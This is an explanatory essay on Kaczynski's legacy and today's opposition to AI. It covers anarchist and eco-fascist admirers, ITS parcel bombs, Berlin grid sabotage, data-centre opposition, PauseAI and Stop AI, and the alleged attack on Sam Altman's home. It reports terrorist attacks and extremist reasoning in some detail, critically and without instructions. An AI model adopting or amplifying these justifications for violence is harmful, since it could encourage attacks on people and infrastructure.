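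Part of this criticism is fair. Paul Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop a way of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and companies used it to turn programs that predicted text into chatbots that millions of people wanted. Research that makes AI more reliable can also make it more profitable. But the criticism applies to particular kinds of safety work, not to a treaty that would stop the most advanced systems from being built. The blogger would presumably oppose such a treaty only because it would leave the rest of industry in place.

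Kaczynski thought technologists who hoped to guide progress were deceiving themselves. He argued that competition would defeat any organisation founded to "shape the advances" of technology. In a footnote he named Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which by then had become MIRI. He also compared the hopes of people like Kurzweil to a religion. He wrote that they awaited a sudden explosion of progress as Christians await the Day of Judgment, and expected to be among the chosen few who would live forever. He suspected that these beliefs came from anxiety about the future of technological society.

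The comparison with religion has the same flaw as the headline about the Unabomber. People can believe something out of anxiety and still be right, so explaining their motives doesn't show whether the belief is true. Kaczynski's argument from competition is much better, and MIRI now partly agrees with it. MIRI wants governments to stop the race because it doesn't trust any competitor to win safely.

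Another problem with the blogger's position is that if a revolution against AI failed, people would have to live with the existing systems, which would be more dangerous if nobody had worked on their safety. The blogger answers that people who fight for what is right should not worry about being realistic. But Kaczynski himself told revolutionaries to take "an empirical approach" to strategy and to discard any of his recommendations that experience showed to be ineffective.

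## Who took up Kaczynski's ideas after his arrest?

Small groups of anarchists and eco-extremists took up Kaczynski's ideas, as did some white supremacists and a few law-abiding organisations. Most adopted only the ideas they agreed with. Some anarchists borrowed his attack on technology but ignored his contempt for the left. White supremacists liked that contempt and added a theory of race that he rejected. Kaczynski disowned several of these admirers before he died in prison in 2023.

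Kaczynski's influence grew slowly. Fleming notes that the manifesto has now appeared in more than a dozen languages, but HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* quotes Kaczynski as saying that he had found people able to spend much time on research for him only since 2011.

People had also attacked computers for political reasons before Kaczynski's manifesto appeared. Between 1980 and 1983, a clandestine French group called CLODO (roughly, "Committee for Liquidating or Subverting Computers") attacked computer companies and offices around Toulouse. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* describes the saboteurs as IT workers. They objected to the use of computers to keep files on people and control them. Their first attacks came fifteen years before the manifesto, so similar sabotage today is not necessarily inspired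 by Kaczynski.

### The anarchists' first response

Anarchists who already opposed technology had to decide what to make of Kaczynski as soon as the FBI arrested him. *Fifth Estate*, an anti-technology paper from Detroit, had particular reason to respond because the neo-Luddite writer Kirkpatrick Sale had guessed in print that it had influenced the Unabomber more than any other publication. Fulano, writing in the paper in autumn 1996, called such guesses irresponsible while the FBI was investigating radicals. The editors found no sign that the bomber had subscribed, and Fulano said they would have rejected the manifesto as "too long, too badly written and too confused".

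Fulano shared Kaczynski's alarm about technology but thought the bombings had achieved nothing. He argued that most of the victims had little power, and that a campaign to cause collapse would probably drive frightened people to rely on the state even more. Unlike Kaczynski, who believed determined minorities make history, Fulano thought only majorities could bring about the change he wanted.

Fulano also used Kaczynski's passage on machines against him. He replied that people already depend on machines so heavily that turning them off would be suicide, and that Kaczynski was recommending this suicide. The objection is strong, given how many deaths Kaczynski himself expected from a breakdown.

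Yet Fulano would "neither condemn nor condone him". He compared Kaczynski's three killings with the far greater number of deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, and thought Kaczynski deserved a pardon on grounds of insanity. John Zerzan, an anarchist writer who wants to give up agriculture as well as industry, praised Kaczynski's "courage and honor", but he judged mail bombs "too random" and did not think the harm to bystanders was justifiable.

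Slade writes in *Does the Unabomber have any relevance to anarchism* that Kaczynski publicly broke with anarchism in 2006. Some anarchists went on citing him. For 2012 alone, Slade lists a Greek cell that quoted him and saboteurs who attacked a logging company in solidarity with him.

### Lubrano's three milieus

In *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano (2025) puts these anarchists and Kaczynski's very different later admirers into one framework. He finds three kinds of complaint in the history of resistance to technology. Some people fear for their material security, as the Luddites did when new ways of working threatened their trades. Others fear for what he calls ontological security, because technology seems to cut them off from each other and from nature. Others see technology as an existential threat to humanity.

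Lubrano finds the most violent extremists among people who see an existential threat and have given up on regulation. He sorts them into three milieus, or loose circles of people with similar beliefs:

- Insurrectionary anarchists want to defend individual freedom. They believe that a technological elite is building a "prison-society", and they see the fight against machines as part of the fight against capitalism. They attack infrastructure, research centres and tech companies, and usually avoid killing.
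- Eco-extremists identify with wild nature, which they believe is at war with technology. They don't hope for a better society. They want revenge on the "hypercivilised", meaning people who have become parts of the machine, and they approve of indiscriminate violence.
- Eco-fascists believe that technology has weakened the bond between the white race and its land. They want to return to an imagined past in which nation and nature lived in harmony, and they expect a race war to bring it back.

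According to Lubrano, all these groups picture technology as one great machine, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Anarchists think it serves an elite conspiracy and also enslaves people by itself, eco-extremists regard it as a cosmic enemy, and eco-fascists blame it for moral and racial decline. They all expect some kind of apocalypse and try to hasten the collapse of industrial society, usually alone or in small cells without leaders. Kaczynski's writings appeal to all of them as both a criticism of modern life and a guide to violence.

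The framework helps explain how people who would normally be enemies can borrow from each other. Lubrano considers these groups a fringe movement and warns against exaggerating the danger. Their shared picture of technology is little help in predicting what any particular group will attack or explaining why, and the individual cases are a better guide.

### ITS and nanotechnology

The most extreme group to start from Kaczynski's ideas, Individualists Tending Toward the Wild (ITS, from its Spanish initials), appeared in Mexico in April 2011. UnHerd quotes Fleming as saying that the group "picked up where Kaczynski left off". *Armed Resistance* (Phillips, 2012), a report for the journal *Nature*, describes six bombs that ITS sent that year, five of them to universities. The first, intended for the head of engineering and nanotechnology at a polytechnic university outside Mexico City, wounded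 a security guard there.

On 8 August, a parcel arrived for Armando Herrera, a computer scientist at the Monterrey Institute of Technology and Higher Education (Monterrey Tec). He asked a colleague, the robotics researcher Alejandro Aceves, to open it. The parcel exploded, driving metal into one of Aceves's lungs, and surgeons could not remove a fragment lodged near his heart. Herrera suffered burns and a burst eardrum.

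In a 5,500-word statement published the day after the bombing, ITS said it had chosen Herrera because he directed the institute's technology-transfer centre, at a university that had "staked everything" on nanotechnology. The bombing might otherwise look like an early attack on AI, since one man studied computers and the other robots. The group also predicted environmental "nanocontamination" and named five more researchers as likely targets. According to an Associated Press report quoted in Reason's *Anti-Nanotech Terrorism by "Individuals Tending Toward the Savage"*, ITS also feared "gray goo", the danger Joy had written about eleven years earlier.

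Phillips lists other research that worried anti-civilisation groups in Mexico, including genetic engineering, cloning, geoengineering and neuroscience, but not AI. Nanotechnology was an obvious local target, since the Mexican government had made it a strategic priority in 2002. ITS called it "the furthest advancement that may yet exist in the history of anthropocentric progress".

The bombs frightened researchers but did not stop their work. Miguel Méndez Rojas, who ran a university department in the field in Puebla, said that the number of students on nanotechnology courses across Mexico rose from 500 in 2011 to 800 the next year. The attacks also hurt the technology's peaceful critics. The ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation, wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnology research and had itself warned about gray goo. Its Latin America director, Silvia Ribeiro, condemned the bombings and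 complained that they were helping nanotechnology by reducing the debate to "nanotech or the bomb". ITS was also hostile to moderates, and sent a device to Greenpeace's office in Mexico City.

ITS and its offshoots later claimed attacks in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Greece, according to UnHerd. These claims need checking because the group has also taken credit for murders in the United States that it did not commit. According to HSToday, its members came to hate humanity in general. They refused to distinguish between the innocent and the guilty, and they expressed support for Islamic State, the 2019 mosque shooting in Christchurch and Covid-19, all of which damaged society. Kaczynski repudiated the group in 2012. He had defended killing as a means to a revolution that would make people free. ITS also used violence but gave up any hope of winning.

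European anarchists also targeted nanotechnology. In 2010, police foiled an attempt to bomb an IBM nanotechnology laboratory near Zurich. In May 2012, anarchists in Genoa shot Roberto Adinolfi, a nuclear engineer, in the leg. Phillips says they chose him because his employer, a subsidiary of the Italian industrial group Finmeccanica, had links to nanotechnology. This can only be part of the explanation, because the attackers' letter warned mainly about nuclear power and the risk of a European Fukushima.

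### Sabotage in Berlin

German anarchists have caused much more disruption, and some of them now name AI among their reasons. Cells calling themselves Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, have sabotaged infrastructure in and around Berlin since 2011. DW's *Berlin blackout* (2026) reports that in 2020 a cell claimed an arson attack on a telecommunications institute, which it accused of helping to develop a Covid-19 tracking app. In March 2024, another attack cut power to Tesla's factory at Grünheide, near Berlin, stopping production and leaving nearby towns without electricity for days. According to German intelligence reports, the saboteurs regard Tesla as the symbol of a "totalitarian system" because of its technology, its effect on the environment and its supposed oppression of people.

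On 3 January 2026, Vulkangruppe set fire to part of the electricity supply in south-west Berlin. About 100,000 people and 74 care homes lost power in freezing weather, according to OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw. Engineers did not complete a temporary repair until 7 January, and the blackout was the city's longest since 1945.

The group wrote that its targets were the fossil fuel economy and "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI. In the passages Computer Weekly quotes, the group complains that the demand for energy is draining the Earth, that digital systems help governments watch people, and that those who stay offline can no longer take part in ordinary life. The group thinks governments and the rich have too much control over the technology, and none of these complaints is about AI escaping human control.

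Vulkangruppe's complaint about life offline resembles Kaczynski's argument that a new technology starts as an option and becomes a necessity. But the group also denounces villas, golf courses and patriarchy, and Kaczynski thought such causes distracted people from the problem of technology. HSToday places Vulkangruppe in an anarchist current that he helped to inspire, but the group's reasons in January drew more on climate politics and anti-capitalism than on his ideas.

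The group apologised to poorer residents and said in a second statement that it would have waited for warmer weather if it had known the consequences. This fits Lubrano's observation that insurrectionary anarchists usually try not to kill. But people who cut off electricity to care homes in January risk killing people, whatever they intend. People claiming to be the original members from 2011 disowned the attack. They wrote that they had opposed German military operations and arms exports and had never meant to attack "basic social services". Nobody has been able to confirm who they are.

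Other attackers in Berlin have had different motives. HSToday links an arson attack on a microchip factory in June 2025 to alarm about AI expressed in anarchist publications. In September 2025, arsonists cut off power to about 50,000 homes and businesses in an attack at the Adlershof technology park. *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) reports that investigators suspect four people from the far-left scene of carrying out that attack and have also identified suspects in the January blackout.

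In October 2026, a previously unknown group called Kinder des Zorns ("Children of Wrath") claimed responsibility for a fire that cut off 19 businesses in Berlin's Marzahn district. *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* (Steinmüller 2026) reports that the group was targeting three companies whose products have both military and civilian uses, and that it wanted to interrupt "capitalist exploitation". Its choice of technology companies does not show that it objected to technology itself.

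### Why the far right admires Kaczynski

White supremacists also borrowed from Kaczynski's manifesto. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, copied parts of it into his own. Christ (2021), in *Why Right-Wing Extremists Love the Unabomber*, reports that he replaced words such as "leftism" with ones such as "multiculturalism". The man who murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 also quoted Kaczynski on leftists, according to *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022), an analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism.

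Before Kaczynski reaches his main argument about technology, he attacks leftists at length. He says they are driven by feelings of inferiority and hate whatever is "strong, good and successful". Readers who don't care about technology can still use these pages, and Breivik reused them with only a few words changed.

Kaczynski's account of modern life is almost as easy to adapt. He argues that a technological society has to weaken family ties and local communities. Christ explains that white supremacists read this as a description of what is happening to white people, though Kaczynski does not blame immigrants or any race. Fulano noticed that Kaczynski also lists racial equality among the official values useful to the industrial system. Kaczynski meant to show that leftists who preach such values are not really rebels, but a racist can read the passage as an argument against equality.

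Kaczynski's strategy also appeals to accelerationists, neo-Nazis who want to worsen social conflict until society collapses. He too wanted to "increase tensions in society to the point where things start to break down". They hope to build a white state after the collapse, while he wanted to prevent industry from returning. His years alone in a cabin add to his appeal as a symbol of resistance. ICCT describes neo-Nazi Telegram channels that venerate him as one of a "holy trinity" with Breivik and Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber.

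Kaczynski called himself an "adversary" of eco-fascists and dismissed Nazism as a "kook ideology". He also recommended that races and cultures mix, although he saw this as revolutionary strategy and not as a matter of justice.

Few of Kaczynski's far-right admirers have acted on his programme. Christ found in 2021 that self-described eco-fascists attacked the same kinds of people as other white supremacists did, and did not attack pipelines or dams. Lubrano counts the 2019 shooting in El Paso, Texas, as an eco-fascist attack. The gunman had complained about corporate pollution, but he targeted Latinos at a Walmart, not technology. The Green Brigade, a small eco-fascist wing of the neo-Nazi group The Base, came a little closer to Kaczynski's programme when it burned a Swedish mink farm in 2020.

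Kaczynski's influence is also easy to overstate. HSToday says his manifesto directly inspired the Christchurch attacker's, whose author killed 51 people. But Christ lists the attacker among terrorists who wrote about the environment without explicitly citing Kaczynski.

A much larger and mostly non-violent audience knows Kaczynski from jokes about "Uncle Ted". *The rise of the Unabomber right* (Ahmari, 2023) describes American online writers who share his longing for nature and his scorn for economic reform. Some of them think the trouble began with farming, thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution. They usually recommend weightlifting and a diet of meat and "clean" food. What they have in common with Kaczynski is mainly a dislike of the left. Many of them revere Elon Musk, and someone who admires the head of Tesla is unlikely to want to abolish industry, so Ahmari is probably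 right that these writers were no cause for alarm.

### Followers who stay within the law

Other people promote Kaczynski's programme by legal means, through organisations such as the Anti-Tech Collective, Wilderness Front and, in France, Anti-Tech Resistance. *Radicals Online* (Brown, 2022) is a master's thesis on Kaczynski and the Anti-Tech Collective.

AI is an obvious subject for such groups to recruit on, but focusing on it could draw them away from Kaczynski, who wrote that the destruction of technology must be the "single, overriding goal". A strict follower can join a demonstration against AI, but cannot count a ban on advanced AI as a victory if the rest of industry survives.

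## Who protests against AI today, and do they reject technology?

Most people who protest against AI today do not reject technology as a whole. Neo-Luddites object to how companies use AI, especially how it affects people's work. Residents object to data centres that companies want to build near them. Groups such as PauseAI fear human extinction and want governments to stop the most advanced systems. The neo-Luddites have the broadest complaint, and their founding manifesto called for dismantling computers, but people who admire the Luddites today mostly want technology on better terms.

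### The neo-Luddites

In March 1990, Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published the neo-Luddites' first programme, *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto*. Kirkpatrick Sale, who later wrote a history of the Luddites, described it in The Anarchist Library's *The Neo-Luddites* as an attempt "to give legitimacy" to people troubled by new technology. Glendinning presented the Luddites as desperate people defending their work, families and towns against the owners' machines. She saw the same concerns in Indian villagers who wrapped themselves around trees to stop bulldozers, and in a Los Angeles businesswoman who attacked a weapons computer with a crowbar and a drill on an air force base.

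"Neo-Luddites are not anti-technology," Glendinning wrote, because making tools is part of being human. She complained that technologies serve the interests of whoever designs them. She therefore thought people were wrong to judge a machine only by what it does for them, and wanted them to ask also what it destroys and who bears the loss. Someone who says "I couldn't live without my word processor," she argued, is forgetting the workers poisoned in electronics factories and the power that databases give to large companies.

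Her programme is hard to reconcile with her claim not to be anti-technology. She wanted to dismantle nuclear, chemical and electromagnetic technologies, genetic engineering, television and computers. She said that computers caused disease, strengthened central political power and cut people off from direct experience. She wanted to replace these technologies with organic farming, community energy from sun, wind and water, and machines simple enough for their users to understand. But most solar panels are semiconductors that factories make with synthetic chemicals, so it is hard to see how anyone could carry out the whole programme.

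Glendinning disagreed with Kaczynski's central claim that people must either accept all of modern technology or destroy all of it. She thought they could sort the good from the bad and invent better kinds, although she also believed this would take a new worldview and not just a few bans. She cited Langdon Winner, Ellul's defender, for the idea that the people who use a technology should help create it.

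Sale's views were closer to Kaczynski's. The FBI had sent the Unabomber's manifesto to several academics, including Sale, hoping to identify its author. According to *Utne Reader*'s *The Luddites are Back*, Sale found it "woodenly written" and "ill-argued", but also wrote in *The Nation* in September 1995 that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views". *Utne Reader* remarked that Kaczynski could have lifted some of his points from Sale's books or Glendinning's writings. Fleming's research on the manifesto points to other sources, and shared reading could explain the similarity without any borrowing, since critics of technology had been reading Ellul and Mumford for decades.

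Other neo-Luddites of the 1990s were much milder than Kaczynski. In April 1996, the month of his arrest, some of them held a "Second Luddite Congress" in Ohio, although there had never been a first. Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress* describes a delegate who announced, "I'm one of the enemy: I work for an engineering firm." Nobody treated him as an enemy. The historian Theodore Roszak wrote in *In Defense of the Living Earth* that he loved films, thought electricity a marvellous convenience and admired the genius behind his word processor. He also feared that people's growing dependence on computers would soon end in disaster. Kaczynski had a similar worry about machines, but Roszak kept using his word processor and thought a neo-Luddite could do so in good conscience.

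In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a history of the Luddites, the American journalist Brian Merchant compares them with today's warehouse workers and drivers managed through apps. He describes the Luddites as skilled workers who understood machines well and objected to owners using machines to take away their livelihoods. This agrees with most of what historians have found about the Midlands knitters. Merchant treats Luddism as a dispute about power at work, with little of Glendinning's hostility to television and electromagnetic fields.

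Trade unions seldom call themselves neo-Luddite, but their demands are closer to the knitters' than hers are. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a rule that studios cannot make them use AI. Video-game performers struck from July 2024 until June 2025, largely over digital copies of their voices and movements, and won rules on consent and pay. Both agreements let companies use AI within limits, much as the knitters would have accepted stocking frames operated by properly trained men at the usual price.

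Some young people also call themselves Luddites. Students in Brooklyn started the Luddite Club a few years ago to spend time together without smartphones or social media, and students elsewhere have since formed similar clubs. They want their attention back, and they can regain much of it by switching to a simpler phone. Workers can't opt out so easily when their employer introduces AI, so their unions bargain and strike.

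Many people in this group distrust talk of extinction. Merchant argued in a 2023 newspaper column that AI companies profit from frightening the public, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful and worth buying. Others complain that a hypothetical catastrophe draws attention away from lost jobs, surveillance and the use of artists' work without payment. They also dislike that the heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction and then kept building AI. A worker who has just lost a contract to a chatbot has little reason to look to those executives for protection.

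These are good reasons to be suspicious of the companies, but they do not show that the danger is small, because a company can exploit a real risk. Some people who warn of the danger also gain nothing by it, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. Neo-Luddites have sometimes used apocalyptic language too. Glendinning ended her manifesto by calling modern life "a way of living that leads to the destruction of all life". The disagreement is mostly about what deserves attention first. A union that wins control over how its members' employers use AI has achieved its aim, but a person who fears superintelligence would consider that a minor matter.

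### Opponents of data centres

Opposition to data centres has involved far more people. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks it in the United States. Its latest report covers April to June 2026. According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), the report identified 843 opposition groups, with at least one in every state except Hawaii. It also counted 45 projects, worth $68 billion, that local opponents had blocked or delayed in those three months.

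The number of groups grew very quickly before that. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found 142 groups in 24 states. There were 396 by the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). In those three months, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 blocked or delayed projects worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in the whole of 2025. So the second quarter brought only ten more groups and considerably fewer disrupted projects.

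The opposition may not have peaked. Relae, which keeps a separate count, found that community opposition ended 16 data center projects between July and September 2026, compared with seven in the same months of 2025. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and blocked four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Relae's figure cannot be compared with Data Center Watch's quarterly totals because it excludes delays.

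Of the $64 billion in Data Center Watch's first report, $46 billion was for projects that opponents had delayed but not blocked. A developer who loses in one county can also try another. The figures are therefore a better measure of the trouble opponents cause the industry than of the computing power they have prevented. The largest American technology companies still planned to spend a record $725 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres.

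The residents' complaints are practical. The first report lists higher electricity bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune, asked who pays when a utility improves its network for a data centre. "It doesn't go to the developer," she said. New data centres often need their own power lines and substations, and a utility can spread the cost over all its customers.

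These protesters use the ordinary methods of local politics, often successfully. In Matthews, a suburb of Charlotte, North Carolina, a developer proposed a project that would have paid for half the city's budget and included features meant to protect the environment. Fortune (2026) reports that residents filled the town meetings and that messages to the mayor, John Higdon, were "999 to one against". Higdon told the developer that the council would reject the plan unanimously, and the developer withdrew it. He was sure that any member who voted for it would have lost office. In Hermantown, Minnesota, opponents delayed a huge campus by challenging the city's environmental review.

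Local governments without a data centre project have begun to restrict them too. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months to write rules on land use and the environment. Independence County, Arkansas, worried about its water, banned new data centres through the end of 2031, although nobody had proposed one there. Most of these measures are temporary, and officials use the time to decide where data centres may go, how loud they may be and who must pay for the grid.

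The opposition also crosses party lines. In the first six weeks of 2026, state legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums. Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to ban data centres. Seventeen ballot measures on data centres advanced during the year's election cycle, and in November voters across the country approved local limits. By September, Data Center Watch had found little evidence that a candidate's position on data centres reliably decides elections, but candidates in both parties were acting as though it could.

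Few of these people seem to object to AI itself. A household that complains about its electricity bill would be satisfied if the developer paid, and someone who complains about noise would be satisfied if the data center were built elsewhere. Neither complaint is close to anti-technology radicalism. The name of the European campaign, "Stop Dirty Data Centres", is similarly limited. DCD's *Two days of anti-data center protests planned across Europe* reports that the campaign called days of action soon after the American votes.

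A survey found that only 8 per cent of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the other 92 per cent probably dislike AI or the companies behind it, and a council meeting is one of the few places where an ordinary person can vote down anything to do with AI. But the figure is weaker evidence of such dislike than it appears. Few Americans live near a data centre at all, so most opponents would live far from one even if neighbours were much more likely to object. Electricity bills also rise well beyond the neighbourhood, so people who live farther away may be objecting to the cost.

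### The groups that want advanced AI stopped

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. The group took its name from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had published two months earlier, asking companies to pause the training of more powerful systems. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the Future of Life Institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder and that the group has local chapters around the world. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who used to work on wild animal welfare.

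Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were both involved in PauseAI before founding Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to break the law, and Elmore would not let them. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman. Stop AI is much smaller than PauseAI and works mainly in San Francisco, where it protests outside AI companies' offices.

| | PauseAI | PauseAI US | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | Utrecht, May 2023 | As a separate American organisation | San Francisco, 2024 |
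| Leadership in 2026 | Maxime Fournes, chief executive | Holly Elmore, executive director | Five co-leaders |
| Main demand | A halt to dangerous frontier AI | A halt to dangerous frontier AI | A permanent worldwide ban on AI that matches or surpasses people |
| Breaking the law | Forbidden | Forbidden, and volunteers sign an agreement | Allowed, if nonviolent |

A pause can end once researchers know how to make advanced AI safe, but Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, and on superintelligence, so proof of safety would not change its demand. Kirchner also had reasons other than human survival. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* quotes a press release in which he said he would find "life not worth living" if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs.

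That sounds rather like Kaczynski's power process, the need to reach goals by one's own effort. But Kaczynski dismissed scientific research as a surrogate activity, whereas Kirchner wanted to keep it for human beings. Stop AI's ban would also leave every other technology alone. Kirchner thought most people would find this moderate, and said that even stopping advanced AI altogether was "not radical amongst the general public".

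PauseAI tries hard to look harmless. It counts property damage as violence and forbids volunteers to block streets or doors. PauseAI US consults the authorities before a protest and inspects the signs. It rejects signs with pictures of blood or figurative language that someone might take as a threat, and it assigns a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. Elmore describes her aim as "democratic change through democratic means", and her group spends much of its time lobbying Congress.

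Stop AI's founders thought this approach was too timid for an emergency. They looked to the tradition of sit-ins and deliberate arrest, and to British climate groups such as Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Between October 2024 and February 2025 they repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's headquarters. In KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent direct action against an imminent threat to people's lives, and said the blockades had "gotten attention around the world".

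On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office. Police arrested several of them. Prosecutors charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, a longtime Bay Area activist in her sixties who joined the group after meeting its founders at a protest about Palestine. The defendants welcomed a trial. In November 2025, a man from their public defender's office climbed on stage during an interview with OpenAI's Sam Altman and handed him a subpoena. Stop AI announced that a jury of "normal people" would be the first to consider whether AI threatened humanity with extinction.

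Members said the court voided the subpoena after Kirchner failed to appear at a hearing, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that can excuse a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In June 2026 the jury convicted her on all four counts listed in Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026): interfering with a business, trespassing in order to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse during a riot.

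The verdict is weak evidence of whether the jurors feared AI. A defendant who pleads necessity normally has to show that the danger was immediate and that she had no lawful way to prevent it. A juror could think extinction quite likely and still doubt that padlocking one door in February 2025 was the only way to stop it. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". That is strong language for a sit-in, but she had a point about the chain, because people inside a building may need to leave quickly. PauseAI US had objected to such protests partly because they obstruct exits.

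Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, reports that Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 during internal disputes, though the group says it removed him. On 1 September he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted the company to stop developing advanced AI and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London.

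Reichstadter took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days and stopped when, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down". Neither company responded, but the strikes led newspapers to write about extinction risk and endangered only the strikers. In early December police arrested Reichstadter at OpenAI's headquarters, accusing him of breaking a judge's order to stay away.

### Kirchner's break with nonviolence

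In October 2025, Stop AI chose a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko. Until then its banners had carried messages such as "AI Will Kill Us All". Hall believed in the danger but thought people who get too frightened "just kind of shut down", and wanted a more hopeful message. Kirchner thought the group was losing its nerve. He was 27, and friends said the thought of AI harming his sister had come to consume him.

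In mid-November Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting after an argument over the wording for a demonstration. Later he demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused because he was worried about what Kirchner might buy, and said Kirchner then hit him several times in the head. The next day Kirchner was apologetic, but according to Hall he also said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

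Stop AI denied Kirchner access to the money, told the police about its concerns and expelled him. Its members stayed in touch with him for several days and did not believe he had a weapon. He agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. Then he missed his court date, and on the morning of Friday 21 November members found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. They warned the major American AI companies, and Stop AI publicly named him and disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms".

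That afternoon OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay indoors, to take off their badges when they left, and not to wear clothes with the company's logo. Reports of what Kirchner intended conflict. Goldman writes that callers told police he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and WIRED cites a police radio recording in which an officer or dispatcher said he might have bought weapons. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and OpenAI's security team found no sign of an active one. Nobody reported an attack. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

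On the evidence available, Stop AI behaved responsibly. Although it was small and had an obvious interest in avoiding bad publicity, it reported its own co-founder and warned its opponents that he might be dangerous. Its statement was clumsier. The group ended it by telling Kirchner, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win," which one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought wholly inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had feared for their safety. PauseAI US stressed in its own statement that it had never worked with Stop AI. It admitted to one joint protest with Kirchner, outside OpenAI in February 2024, when he was still organising under the name No AGI.

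Stop AI has since spent much of its effort on repairing itself. Members of Extinction Rebellion have been advising it on how activists can look after one another. Remmelt Ellen, one of its advisers, asked people to stop announcing that AI might kill everyone by 2027. For its last public event of 2025, the group held a vigil at City Hall instead of at an AI company. Members prayed for the protection of every human life, including the lives of people who work at AI companies. In April 2026, after a man attacked Altman's home, co-leader Valerie Sizemore argued that nonviolent protest mattered even more because it gave people "something other than violence to do".

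### Common ground and refusals to cooperate

Nearly all of these protesters complain that a few companies are making decisions for everybody else. Residents resent the nondisclosure agreements that developers ask local officials to sign. Kaufmyn told Morgan that the trouble with AI comes from having "corporations running the world". Merchant's readers would agree with her, and so would many of the people at a town meeting in North Carolina. Kaczynski would not have fully agreed, because he thought that executives had lost control of the technological system too. If companies are in charge, voters and unions can hope to restrain them without bringing down industry.

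This shared complaint has made some alliances possible. Besides extinction, Stop AI now talks about surveillance, autonomous weapons, lost jobs and the use of natural resources. Hall has suggested a global general strike before AI replaces so many workers that a strike would no longer hurt anyone. In Britain, Extinction Rebellion co-founder Roger Hallam promoted a new group in early 2026, Pull the Plug, whose website asks for "ordinary people" to have a say in how AI affects their lives. The group planned a "March Against the Machines" on OpenAI's London office that February. In March, Stop AI joined a San Francisco protest called "Stop the AI Race".

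A broader message attracts more people, but their goals may conflict. Kirchner fell out with the rest of Stop AI partly over its new message, and someone who expects extinction within a few years has some reason to object when a speech on that subject shifts to water. PauseAI has kept its single demand and strict rules, and still refuses to work with Stop AI.

Opponents of data centres would be the most useful allies for people who fear superintelligence, since training it takes enormous computing power and local councils have shown that they can delay construction. But the complaints that Data Center Watch lists have nothing to do with extinction, and the two groups can want different things. Residents may be satisfied when a project moves to another county, where the same company can train the same system. MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to gather their most powerful chips into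 monitored buildings, and some town would have to accept the noise and electricity demand of those buildings.

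## Has fear of AI led to violence?

Fear that AI will wipe out humanity appears to have led to at least one serious attack, on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. The man accused of it has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says he was psychotic at the time. Most of the other attacks and threats since 2025 have been about data centres, and some have no clear motive. It is hard to explain why a very few of the millions of people who share these worries turn to violence.

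### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb over the fence of Altman's house in San Francisco. Prosecutors say it was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. They allege that he then walked to OpenAI's headquarters and told security guards he wanted to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. He was allegedly carrying a list of names and home addresses of AI companies' executives, board members and investors.

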